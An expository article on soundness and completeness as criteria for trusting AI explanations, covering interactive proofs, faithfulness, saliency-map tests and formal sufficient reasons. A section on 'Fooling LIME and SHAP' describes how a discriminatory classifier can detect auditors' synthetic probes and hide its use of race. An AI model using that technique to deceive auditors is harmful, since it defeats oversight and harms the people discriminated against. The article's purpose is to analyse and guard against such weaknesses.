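# Soundness and Completeness as Standards for Trusting AI Explanations

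## What it means for an explanation to be complete and sound

Soundness and completeness are standards for judging proofs, and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply them to explanations. AI systems often explain their answers to give people grounds for trusting them. An image classifier's answer may come with a heat map of the pixels that influenced it, and a language model may write out its reasoning before answering. These grounds are stronger when proper explanations of true claims usually convince the person or program checking them (completeness) and misleading explanations of false claims rarely do (soundness).

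The terms "sound" and "complete" come from logic. A system of rules is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves everything that is true. In the 1980s computer scientists applied both terms to a new kind of proof, the interactive proof, and added chance and a party who may be lying to the definitions.

### Prover, verifier and claim

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, started from the difference between a proof written down in a book and a proof "explained in class". A written proof has to cover every possible question in advance, while listeners in class can ask questions where they are stuck, which makes the lecturer's job much easier.

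An interactive proof has two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power but is not trusted. The verifier can make random choices, but the number of steps it takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Both see the same claim and exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. In the simplest case, the prover sends a single message, a certificate that the verifier checks on its own. Most explanations of AI outputs have this form. The parties can be programs or people, and in prover-verifier games researchers train one model for each role.

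Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) put two conditions on a prover and verifier in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. The completeness error, c, is the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, and the soundness error, s, is the probability that it accepts a false one.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover with which the verifier accepts every true claim with probability at least 1 − c.
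- Soundness: with any prover whatever, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s.

As the input length n grows, both errors must shrink faster than 1/nᵏ for every fixed power k.

Completeness requires only one prover that succeeds, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has thought of yet. Anyone can therefore demonstrate completeness by producing a prover and showing that it works. A thousand failed attempts at cheating don't establish soundness, because the next attempt might succeed, so a proof of soundness has to cover every strategy at once. Such a proof gives the verifier a guarantee that does not depend on the prover's honesty. As Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff remark, the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

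Weaker guarantees are common. If soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, theorists call the protocol an interactive argument instead of a proof. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of methods for checking AI outputs. Some bound the chance of a false acceptance for every strategy a prover might use, while others bound only the average error over some collection of tasks. That average can be low even if one particular trick works every time.

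A figure for soundness or completeness means little without the other. A verifier that accepts every claim has a completeness error of zero, and one that rejects every claim is perfectly sound. A rejection also doesn't show that the claim was false, since a correct answer can be rejected because its explanation is clumsy. The definition requires the honest prover to get true claims accepted, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that false claims are false.

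### The colour-blind verifier

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls of the same size, weight and texture, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier shows one ball, puts both behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows a ball again. The prover has to say whether the verifier swapped them.

If the claim is true and the balls differ, the prover can see whether the verifier swapped them and gets every round right, so the completeness error is zero. If the claim is false and the balls are identical, the prover sees the same thing whether or not the verifier swapped them. No amount of cleverness or computing power helps, so the prover has to guess and is right with probability 1/2. A false claim therefore passes two rounds with probability 1/4, and twenty rounds with probability of about one in a million.

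This result depends on two conditions. First, the coin toss must stay secret, because a liar who could see it in a mirror behind the verifier would pass every round. Second, the balls must not differ in anything except colour. If both balls were red but one had a small scratch, the prover could pass twenty rounds even though the claim about colour was false. The test shows only that the prover can tell the balls apart, so concluding that their colours differ requires assuming that they are otherwise identical.

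Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff use the same logic in their first example, with numbers in place of balls. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo x if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. Modulo 7, leaving out multiples of 7, the squares have remainders 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a residue. The verifier secretly picks a random number z, tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of either z² or 3z² depending on the result. The first is always 1, 2 or 4 and the second always 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell how the coin landed. If the prover had instead claimed that 2 is not a residue, the claim would have been false, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. Both messages would then have come from the same set of numbers in the same proportions, and the prover could only have guessed. With n coin tosses, a false claim passes with probability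 1/2ⁿ.

Anyone can list the squares modulo 7. For a large x whose prime factors the verifier does not know, there is no known quick way to decide whether a number is a square modulo x, yet the prover can still convince the verifier. The verifier does not learn how the prover sorted the numbers. In the paper, the prover does this "(somehow)", and the guarantee holds whatever the method.

### The price of repetition

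In the game with the balls, the honest prover never makes a mistake, so it always passes all twenty rounds. Suppose instead that it passes each round with probability 95%, perhaps because the light is bad or the verifier sometimes mishears. Its chance of passing all twenty is about 36%. Zhang and colleagues include this trade-off in their theory of a person questioning a language model about a claim. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

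The usual solution is to let the prover fail some rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest repeating the whole protocol many times and taking the majority vote. More generally, the verifier can set a threshold between the pass rates of an honest prover and a cheating one. If fifteen correct rounds out of twenty are enough, the prover with the 95% rate succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and the guesser about 2% of the time. Both error rates keep shrinking with more rounds, as long as the honest prover's pass rate is higher than the cheating prover's.

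However, repetition helps only if a cheat who has survived so far still faces a fresh chance of being caught in the next round. A new coin toss each round ensures this. But if a neural network that runs without randomness accepts a misleading argument once, it will accept the same argument every time, so running it twenty times is no better than running it once. Using twenty human readers also helps little if they share a blind spot.

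### What an acceptance is worth

The two error rates start from whether a claim is true and give the chance of acceptance. Someone with an accepted claim in hand wants to go the other way. For that they also need the share of true claims among all those submitted, the base rate. If p is that share, the proportion of accepted claims that are true is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s].

Suppose a verifier has 90% completeness, so that c is 10%, and a soundness error of 10%. Out of 1,000 claims, half of them true, it accepts 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so 90% of the claims it accepts are true. If only a tenth of the claims are true, the same verifier accepts 90 of the 100 true claims and 90 of the 900 false ones, so only half of the claims it accepts are true.

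| Share of claims that are true | Completeness error | Soundness error | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 91% |

The last two rows show that when true claims are rare, eliminating the completeness error hardly helps, but cutting the soundness error to a tenth of its size makes acceptances trustworthy again.

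The base rate, the share of claims that are true, is also the number the verifier controls least. It drops when the questions get harder, and it drops further if a dishonest prover can choose which claims to argue for. A worst-case soundness error doesn't depend on the base rate, because it applies to each false claim separately, but it is easy to misread as a degree of belief. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the verifier keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes that check. In the game with the balls, the value would double every round and reach 32 after five, enough for a soundness error below 5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this value is not the probability that the claim is true. If a tenth of all claims are true, five correct rounds raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, which is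 a probability of 78%.

### The answer and the reason for it

In the examples so far, it was clear what the prover was claiming, but with an AI explanation it often isn't. The explanation may support the claim that the answer is right, or the claim that the model gave this answer for this reason, and either claim can be true when the other is false. Suppose a language model states that 17 × 19 = 323 and writes out the long multiplication. A reader who checks the lines can confirm that the answer is correct, but can't tell from them whether the network multiplied that way or had memorised the product. Conversely, a model can get an answer wrong and come with a true account of what led to the mistake, which is what an engineer needs to repair the model.

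Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. A system can give plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful, for instance if a separate component is trained on explanations written by people and generates similar text for each new decision. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind the judge could receive.

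Explanations that help people make better decisions aren't necessarily sound, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. The highlights are excellent evidence of whether the answer is right, but by design they give a false account of the model's reasoning. One could add that they are good evidence only while nobody has an interest in misleading users, since a system built to get wrong answers accepted would highlight content words every time. The users' success shows only that one cooperative explainer helped them, whereas soundness concerns explainers that may try to mislead them.

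According to Jacovi and Goldberg, an unaided reader cannot verify a claim about the model's reasons. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Comparing the explanation with correct answers supplied by people does not solve the problem, because those answers bring in ideas of what the model ought to have done. The explanation must therefore be tested against the model's behaviour. One such test, erasure, removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as most important to see whether the output changes, or the least important parts to see whether it stays the same.

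The paper sets out three assumptions that these tests rest on and that researchers tend to leave unstated. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Erasure relies on this third assumption, which is doubtful for language, since neither word in "not bad" contributes what it would alone.

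Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. That seems right for an engineer using a method that has no stake in the outcome. It suits soundness less well, because soundness concerns which false claims a dishonest prover can get accepted. Such a prover would choose inputs from the region where the explanation and the model diverge, and a good average score is little evidence of faithfulness there.

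Another response is to give up the claim about the model's reasons and check only the answer. Zhang and colleagues take this approach, which they call verifiability without transparency. The user tests the content of the model's argument but never sees the model's internal state. That may be enough for a schedule or a mathematical result, but it would not be enough for the judge, because the legal question is partly what the prediction rested on.

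### Rival meanings of the two words

Terminology varies between papers. Chen, Subhash and colleagues surveyed the properties that researchers want from explanations and found papers that use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Soundness" and "completeness" have at least three other uses in this field, none of which is defined in terms of a lying prover.

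Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its share in the output. For these methods, completeness commonly means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant 0.8 and a neutral reference applicant 0.3. Scores of +0.4 for income, +0.2 for savings and −0.1 for debt are complete because they sum to 0.5. Scores of +0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 are also complete, though they explain the same decision differently. False explanations can therefore meet this standard as easily as true ones. *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia et al., 2023) proves that no attribution algorithm can combine completeness with specificity, additivity and baseline invariance. It instead proposes a notion of sound explanation, which requires enough information to explain the system's predictions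 causally.

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) defines soundness and completeness by comparing explanations with a model's inputs and outputs. A method of explaining is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if it can explain the model's output on any input. For example, the rule "the model approves everyone who earns more than 50,000" is sound if the model does approve all of them. A method that can explain approvals but not refusals is incomplete. This kind of soundness comes close to faithfulness, and for some models a program can prove something like it by finding a set of features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. But it covers only behaviour, so an explanation that is sound for one model is also sound for another that reaches identical outputs by different reasoning. Concluding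 that a sound explanation describes the model's reasoning therefore requires the first of the three assumptions above, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning.

The oldest of these uses concerns ordinary users. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, took the terms from formal logic and explained them using the courtroom oath. Soundness is "nothing but the truth" about the underlying system, and completeness is "the whole truth". They gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single one-question tree trained to imitate their results. The researchers varied completeness by changing how much of the system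 the explanations covered, for example by showing five, ten or all fifteen of the listeners with similar taste that the recommendations were based on.

The researchers then scored each person's understanding of the recommender by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. The group that received the fullest and most accurate explanations took three of the top four scores, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overwhelm people. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for understanding, though very low soundness made the explanations more tiring to follow and led participants to trust them less. With 17 people spread over four versions, the study suggests this conclusion but does not establish it. The loss of trust also can't be relied on as a safeguard against deception, because participants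 were reacting to explanations that were too simple, and nobody in the study was trying to make a false one convincing.

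## Image heat maps that can justify the wrong label

We can use heat maps for image classifiers to test directly whether an explainer can make a false claim convincing. The program that draws the map, called a saliency method, takes a network, an image and a label, and scores each pixel's importance to that label. Some methods calculate these scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others search for a mask, a small set of pixels that alone is enough for the network to give the label.

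In terms of interactive proofs, the saliency method is the prover, the heat map is its only message, and the verifier is the network, run again on an altered copy of the image. The claim to be proved is that the network gives this image a particular label, which can be true even if the label is wrong. Most saliency methods accept any label as input, so anyone can request a map for a label the network did not choose, and that map is then offered as evidence for a false claim.

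### The insertion and deletion tests

The insertion test starts from a blank grey image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The tester records the network's probability for the label at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the probability of "bird" jumps from 0 to 0.9 once the top tenth of the pixels is back, and stays there. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the jump comes only when half the pixels are back, the score is 0.45.

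The deletion test is a form of erasure that removes the most important pixels first. A steep fall in probability gives a low score, which is good. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which proposes a new saliency method, ran both tests in 224 steps of 224 pixels each and used a blurred copy of the image instead of plain grey. Language-model researchers apply similar tests, called sufficiency and comprehensiveness, to highlighted words.

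### Masks for labels the network rejected

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that if a network still answers "ship" when most of the photograph is grey, the remaining pixels did not necessarily produce the answer, because the positions of the grey pixels can also carry a signal. A search that can grey out any pixels can create edges and patterns that the photograph does not contain.

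They demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled one picture a ship and another a bird, each with a probability of at least 0.99. It gave "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird a probability of at most 0.00001. Masks for the correct labels had high insertion scores, about 0.94 for the ship and 0.90 for the bird. The same procedure also produced a cat mask for the ship with a score of 0.18 and a frog mask for the bird with a score of 0.71. Since the score averages over all mask sizes, the network must have given "frog" a high probability at many of them, although it gave "frog" almost no probability for the full picture.

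Earlier researchers knew of such "mask artifacts" and recommended a penalty on ragged masks to prevent them. Gupta and colleagues used that penalty and still found the cat and frog examples.

Choosing pixels selectively can mislead even if the grey areas add no signal. Imagine a classifier that adds up contributions from six pixels and outputs "ship" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The contributions are +5, +4, +3, −1, −2 and −3, so the total is +6 and the output is "ship". A mask that keeps the first three pixels gives +12 and supports "ship", while one that keeps the last three gives −6 and supports "cat". Both masks show real pixels from the image, and the classifier gives each masked image the label its mask supports. A test that checks only the "ship" mask would not reveal that another mask can support "cat".

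### Two bounds on the mask's score

Gupta and colleagues therefore require the mask's score to follow the network's own probability for every label. Let f(x, a) be the probability that the network gives label a for the full image x, and let g(x, a, m) be the insertion score of the heat map m that the method produces for that label. For numbers α and β of at most 1,

- the method is α-complete if g(x, a, m) ≥ α · f(x, a);
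- the method is β-sound if g(x, a, m) ≤ f(x, a) / β.

Completeness is a lower bound on the score, so a label with a high probability under the network must get a mask with a high score, while soundness is an upper bound that prevents low-probability labels from getting one. If α and β both equal 1, the score equals the probability. The sum rule for attribution scores is also called completeness, but it is much weaker. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) points out that rescaling can make even a poor map satisfy it.

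Gupta and colleagues score a map's completeness as g/f and its soundness as f/g, each capped at 1. For each image they keep the worst value over all labels, then average over images. In one example, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compared a method by Phang and colleagues with two versions of their own, which differ in how strongly they penalize ragged masks.

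| Method | Mask score for "desk" (network: 0.67) | Mask score for "desktop computer" (network: 0.13) | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weaker penalty | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

(Gupta and colleagues calculated the ratios before rounding, so some differ slightly from what the rounded figures give.)

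The weaker penalty scores best on completeness. But its mask raises the network's probability for "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29, which gives a soundness of 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. Phang and colleagues' method understates the probability of both labels.

In practice the formulas also need floors, which stop labels of negligible probability from dominating the result. For soundness, any probability below the floor counts as equal to it. The frog mask would have a soundness of about 0.0014 (0.001/0.71) with the floor of 0.001 that Gupta and colleagues used in their main comparison, but 0.14 with the floor of 0.1 that they used for some of their CIFAR-10 results. Soundness scores from experiments with different floors are therefore not comparable.

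A larger difference from interactive proofs is that Gupta and colleagues consider the worst label but not the worst prover. They score only the one map that the method under test returns. A method can therefore have a soundness near 1 on a network even when another search would easily find a convincing frog mask. The score describes the method and gives little protection against maps produced by other methods.

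The two bounds also don't show that the network relied on the highlighted pixels when it classified the whole image. Gupta and colleagues also searched for several masks of the same image that overlapped as little as possible, each of which was enough for the correct label. It would be odd to call each of these masks the reason for the network's answer.

### The comparison on Imagenette

Gupta and colleagues' method searches for a separate mask for each image and label. It keeps the chosen pixels, fills the rest with pixels from a random training image, and adjusts the mask until the network gives the label a high probability. Filling with another image makes the task harder than filling with grey, because the chosen pixels have to outweigh whatever that image shows. One penalty keeps the mask small and another keeps it smooth. The method learns the mask at a quarter of the image's resolution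 in each direction and then enlarges it (upsampling), which rules out fine speckles.

They tested it on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the large image collection ImageNet, using a standard network called ResNet50. The table shows some of their results.

| Heat map | Insertion score | Worst-case completeness | Worst-case soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default method | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
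| Without upsampling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Weaker smoothness penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Grey filling during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Random numbers | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob at the centre of the image | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The version with the weaker penalty scores better on both insertion and completeness. Only its soundness score counts strongly against it. Dropping the upsampling likewise raises completeness by 0.02 and lowers soundness by 0.26.

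The last two rows are a reason to read all three columns with caution. The central blob ignores both the image and the network, yet its insertion score equals that of the default method. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to photographers centering their subjects. When they used only the corners of the images, the blob's insertion score fell to 0.62 and its soundness to 0.54. Random numbers have a soundness of 0.69, better than the default method without upsampling, because a random map rarely gives strong support to any label.

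### Why smoothness helps

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in a mask. A single solid patch has a lower total variation than a scatter of dots, so penalising total variation pushes the search towards solid patches. The usual argument for this penalty was that it produces masks that look natural to people. Gupta and colleagues found that argument insufficient, because what looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network. They justified the penalty on the grounds that it makes wrong labels harder to support.

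They prove a version of this for a linear classifier like the one with six pixels. Suppose there are d contributions, none of them much larger than the rest, and their total favours the correct label by at least a margin γ. If the prover may keep any set of contributions, it can nearly always support the wrong label by picking those that point that way. Now shuffle the contributions at random and allow only unbroken intervals, which are the one-dimensional equivalent of a solid patch. For a permitted chance of failure δ, the theorem has two parts:

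- Completeness: with probability at least 1 − δ, some interval of length on the order of (1/γ²) · log(1/δ) supports the correct label.
- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, no interval of length on the order of (1/γ²) · log(d/δ) supports the wrong one.

After shuffling, any interval is a random sample of the contributions, and the average of a large random sample is usually close to the overall average, which favours the correct label. The chance that a sample of length L favours the wrong label instead shrinks exponentially with γ²L. Completeness requires only one interval to favour the correct label, but soundness requires all of them to, so the proof adds up the chances of failure over every interval, which is why d appears in the second logarithm. The sum stays small because there are few intervals. Among 1,000 contributions there are 901 intervals of length 100, but more than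 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 contributions that need not be adjacent.

Unlike the scores in the tables, this soundness holds no matter who proposes the interval. The verifier must reject anything that isn't an interval of the required length, and the prover must have no control over the shuffle. In the image experiments, the penalty is only part of the method's own search, so another prover could leave it out. The theorem also doesn't carry over to real photographs, because their pixels aren't shuffled. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, so a solid patch is not a random sample of the image.

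The experimental results moved in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the effect varied. On ImageNet, with a smaller network and only the two most probable labels considered, the penalty raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.70. Completeness fell from 0.97 to 0.76, although Gupta and colleagues describe the loss as slight. On CIFAR-10, with all ten labels, even the strongest penalty raised worst-case soundness only from 0.10 to 0.19. That experiment used a floor of 0.1, so a soundness of 0.19 corresponds to a rejected label whose mask scores about 0.53.

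### One mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' method matches the default method's soundness of 0.84 on Imagenette. It computes a mask for the network's top label and returns that mask whatever label the user asks about. Its soundness is high because it never searches for evidence in favour of a wrong label and so rarely finds any. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they allow that it can be unintentional. When they made their own method do the same, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall.

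Completeness does not suffer as one would expect, even though a mask for "desk" should be poor evidence for "desktop computer". This is partly because any label with a probability below the completeness floor, 0.01 in this experiment, automatically gets the maximum completeness score. On images where the network is nearly certain, ignoring the other labels therefore does not lower a method's score.

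To detect methods that return the same mask for every label, Gupta and colleagues calculated completeness for only the incorrect labels, on images where the second most probable label had a probability of at least 0.01. Such methods did badly. The same failing appears in pictures with two animals. For a photograph containing elephants and zebras, Phang and colleagues' method returned the same mask for both labels, covering both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' method marked them separately. A simpler check is to compare the maps for different labels directly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, lists five papers that do this. This check would catch identical masks, though a method could pass it by making small, meaningless changes between labels.

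The loophole exists because the test uses only the method being scored to find support for wrong labels, and that method scores better when it fails to find any.

Gupta and colleagues warn that someone might present good scores as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses, and say the scores should be "a sanity check rather than a proof". They recommend running other tests too, such as randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes. They also say that soundness needs attention only while people design and evaluate a method, not once it is in use. That is reasonable when the designers are honest and users know which method produced their map, but it doesn't help a user who receives a single map from someone with an interest in the outcome.

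### Later work on masks that leak

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied systems in which one model selects features and a second model predicts the label from them. If the two models train together, the choice of features can encode the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a similar leak in tests that remove the pixels a heat map marks as important and retrain the classifier on the rest. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, and the test removes it. But the hole shows where the object was, so the retrained classifier can still answer correctly, and the good map gets a bad score.

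They separate the effects with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test is supposed to measure, and the second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If grey pixels show exactly where the mask was, that term is zero and the information in the mask's shape counts in full toward the left side. Their remedy, ROAD, fills the holes with noisy estimates so that the mask is hard to detect, and it needs no retraining.

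A classifier retrained on masked images can learn to use the masked regions as clues to the label. Gupta and colleagues did not retrain their network, yet masks could still push it towards "frog". A network that has never seen masked images may respond to them in odd ways, which *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes as a major concern with tests that skip retraining. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the issue but say that trained networks generally cope well with masked images. The frog result suggests that networks cope less well when masks are optimised to mislead.

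ROAD reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred existing heat maps, or spread out their peaks, without using the model again. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAD results in most comparisons. The smoothness penalty could therefore also improve a map's results on this kind of test without making the map more faithful. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used small logic problems for which the researchers knew exactly which inputs mattered. On the more complex problems, the pattern of blanked-out inputs consistently carried information about the class.

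In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a different criticism, which also applies to the measures of Gupta and colleagues. Tests like insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. Importance scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three features get the same result as scores of 1, 1.1 and 100, even though the second set gives the last feature nearly all the importance. Li and colleagues propose their own "soundness", the share of a map's total score that falls on features the model really uses, and "completeness", the share of the useful information that the map covers. These resemble precision and recall, and neither uses a map of a wrong label.

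Few papers have adopted the idea of testing every label. Dembinsky and colleagues list 75 papers under tests that alter an input according to its heat map, and the paper by Gupta and colleagues is not among them. Dembinsky and colleagues mention two other papers that evaluate maps for all classes, not just the predicted one. The leak through the mask's shape has received more attention. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which introduces a new saliency method, reports ROAD results specifically to guard against it.

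## Explanations with a logical guarantee

A dishonest company can build its model so that an unaltered explanation method gives a false account of it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this to LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods. They imagine a company that wants to deploy a classifier that discriminates by race. A regulator can run the classifier but cannot look inside it, and uses LIME or SHAP to find out which features matter.

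LIME and SHAP both make many altered copies of one person's record, run the classifier on them and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. They treat each feature's weight as its importance. LIME adds random noise to the values, while SHAP replaces some of them with typical values from other records. Many of the copies describe unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old who has spent thirty years in prison.

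Slack and colleagues trained a second program to recognise such copies and built it into the classifier. The classifier predicts from race alone when a record looks real, and from a meaningless extra feature unrelated to race when it looks artificial. It therefore applies the discriminatory rule to real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless one.

On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, LIME ranked the meaningless feature first for every test record. In one example, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0. SHAP identified the wrong feature in 84% of cases. The disguise was imperfect against SHAP because the classifier sometimes mistook real records for artificial ones, so it agreed with the discriminatory rule on only 91% of real records. When Slack and colleagues used two meaningless features instead of one, they kept race out of first place in only 67% of cases. SHAP's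 scores obey the sum rule for attribution scores, which tends to spread credit over several features.

Calculating the scores more precisely would not solve the problem. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on exact SHAP values, but even an exact value is vulnerable to this trick if it depends on artificial records.

### Sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, argue that an explanation should come with a proof that covers every possible input. Suppose a classifier κ gives the class c for an input v. A set X of features is sufficient if, for every input x,

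(xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) implies κ(x) = c.

The set is a sufficient reason, also known as an abductive explanation, if removing any one feature would break this guarantee.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when "(a and b) or c" is true and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0), the sufficient reason is {a, b}, because the output stays 1 whatever the value of c. The shorter reason {a} is not sufficient, because one counterexample is enough to refute a proposed reason, and the input (1, 0, 0) has the same value of a but gives 0.

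Heuristic methods lack this guarantee. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves one and rejects the other, but gives both the same reason, their age range and income range. For some datasets and models, researchers found that up to 99.7% of explanations fit opposite outcomes in this way. This cannot happen with sufficient reasons, because everyone who matches a sufficient reason gets the same outcome.

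The frog mask that Gupta and colleagues found for a photograph of a bird would also fail. The photograph contains every pixel in the mask, and the network labels it "bird", so the photograph is a counterexample. But if a network mistakes a bird for a frog, "frog" has a sufficient reason, as does any other label the network assigns.

Sufficient reasons would also expose the disguised classifier, at least for defendants whom the racial rule labels "high risk" but the meaningless feature would label "low risk". Changing only such a defendant's race changes the prediction to "low risk", because the racial rule now gives that label if the new record looks real, and the meaningless feature gives it if the record looks artificial. Every sufficient reason for the original prediction therefore includes race. To find such a reason, however, the regulator would need access to the model's internals.

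### Choosing among true reasons

For the input (1, 1, 1), both {a, b} and {c} are sufficient reasons. Which one a program finds can depend on the order in which it tests the features. The usual procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, putting a feature back if the rest no longer suffice. Trying to drop a, then b, then c leaves {c}, while trying c first leaves {a, b}.

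This allows a prover to be dishonest. Suppose a is a high income, b is high savings and c is being a man, so that the bank lends to all men but only to women with both high income and high savings. When a man with both gets a loan, the bank can give {income, savings} as the reason. That explanation is sound, but the bank has concealed that being a man would have been enough.

To rule this out, an auditor must check whether gender appears in any sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that a program can do this quickly for decision trees. For rules that join several "and" conditions with "or", like the one above, the problem is in general at least as hard as any problem in a class that theorists believe is larger than NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

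An auditor can also list all the reasons from the changes that would alter the output. For (1, 1, 1), the smallest sets of features whose change can turn the output to 0 are {a, c} and {b, c}. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, and the minimal sets that do so are {c} and {a, b}.

### How a verifier looks for a counterexample

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a network small enough to check by hand. Its three inputs range from 0 to 4, and it has two hidden neurons:

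- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network outputs class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the output is class 1.

Suppose the proposed reason is {x₁, x₃}. The verifier holds x₁ at 1 and x₃ at 3 and searches for a value of x₂ that gives class 2. Since h₂ is max(0, x₂ − 4) and x₂ is at most 4, h₂ is always 0. No counterexample exists, so the reason is sufficient. {x₁} alone is not sufficient, because the verifier finds that the input (1, 4, 0) gives class 2, with h₁ at 2 and h₂ at 3. {x₃} alone also fails, at (0, 4, 3).

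The inputs here are continuous, so no program can try them all. An exact verifier splits the problem into combinations of which hidden neurons are zero and which are positive. Within each combination the network is linear, so standard methods can determine whether the linear inequalities have a solution. Two neurons give at most four combinations, but 50 neurons give up to 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. Good verifiers can skip most of them, though not always.

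Faster verifiers calculate bounds on the neurons' values. Suppose a network's score is 1 + h − h′, where h and h′ are neurons that always equal each other and range between 0 and 4. The score is always 1, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately can show only that it lies between −3 and 5, so it cannot certify that the score is positive.

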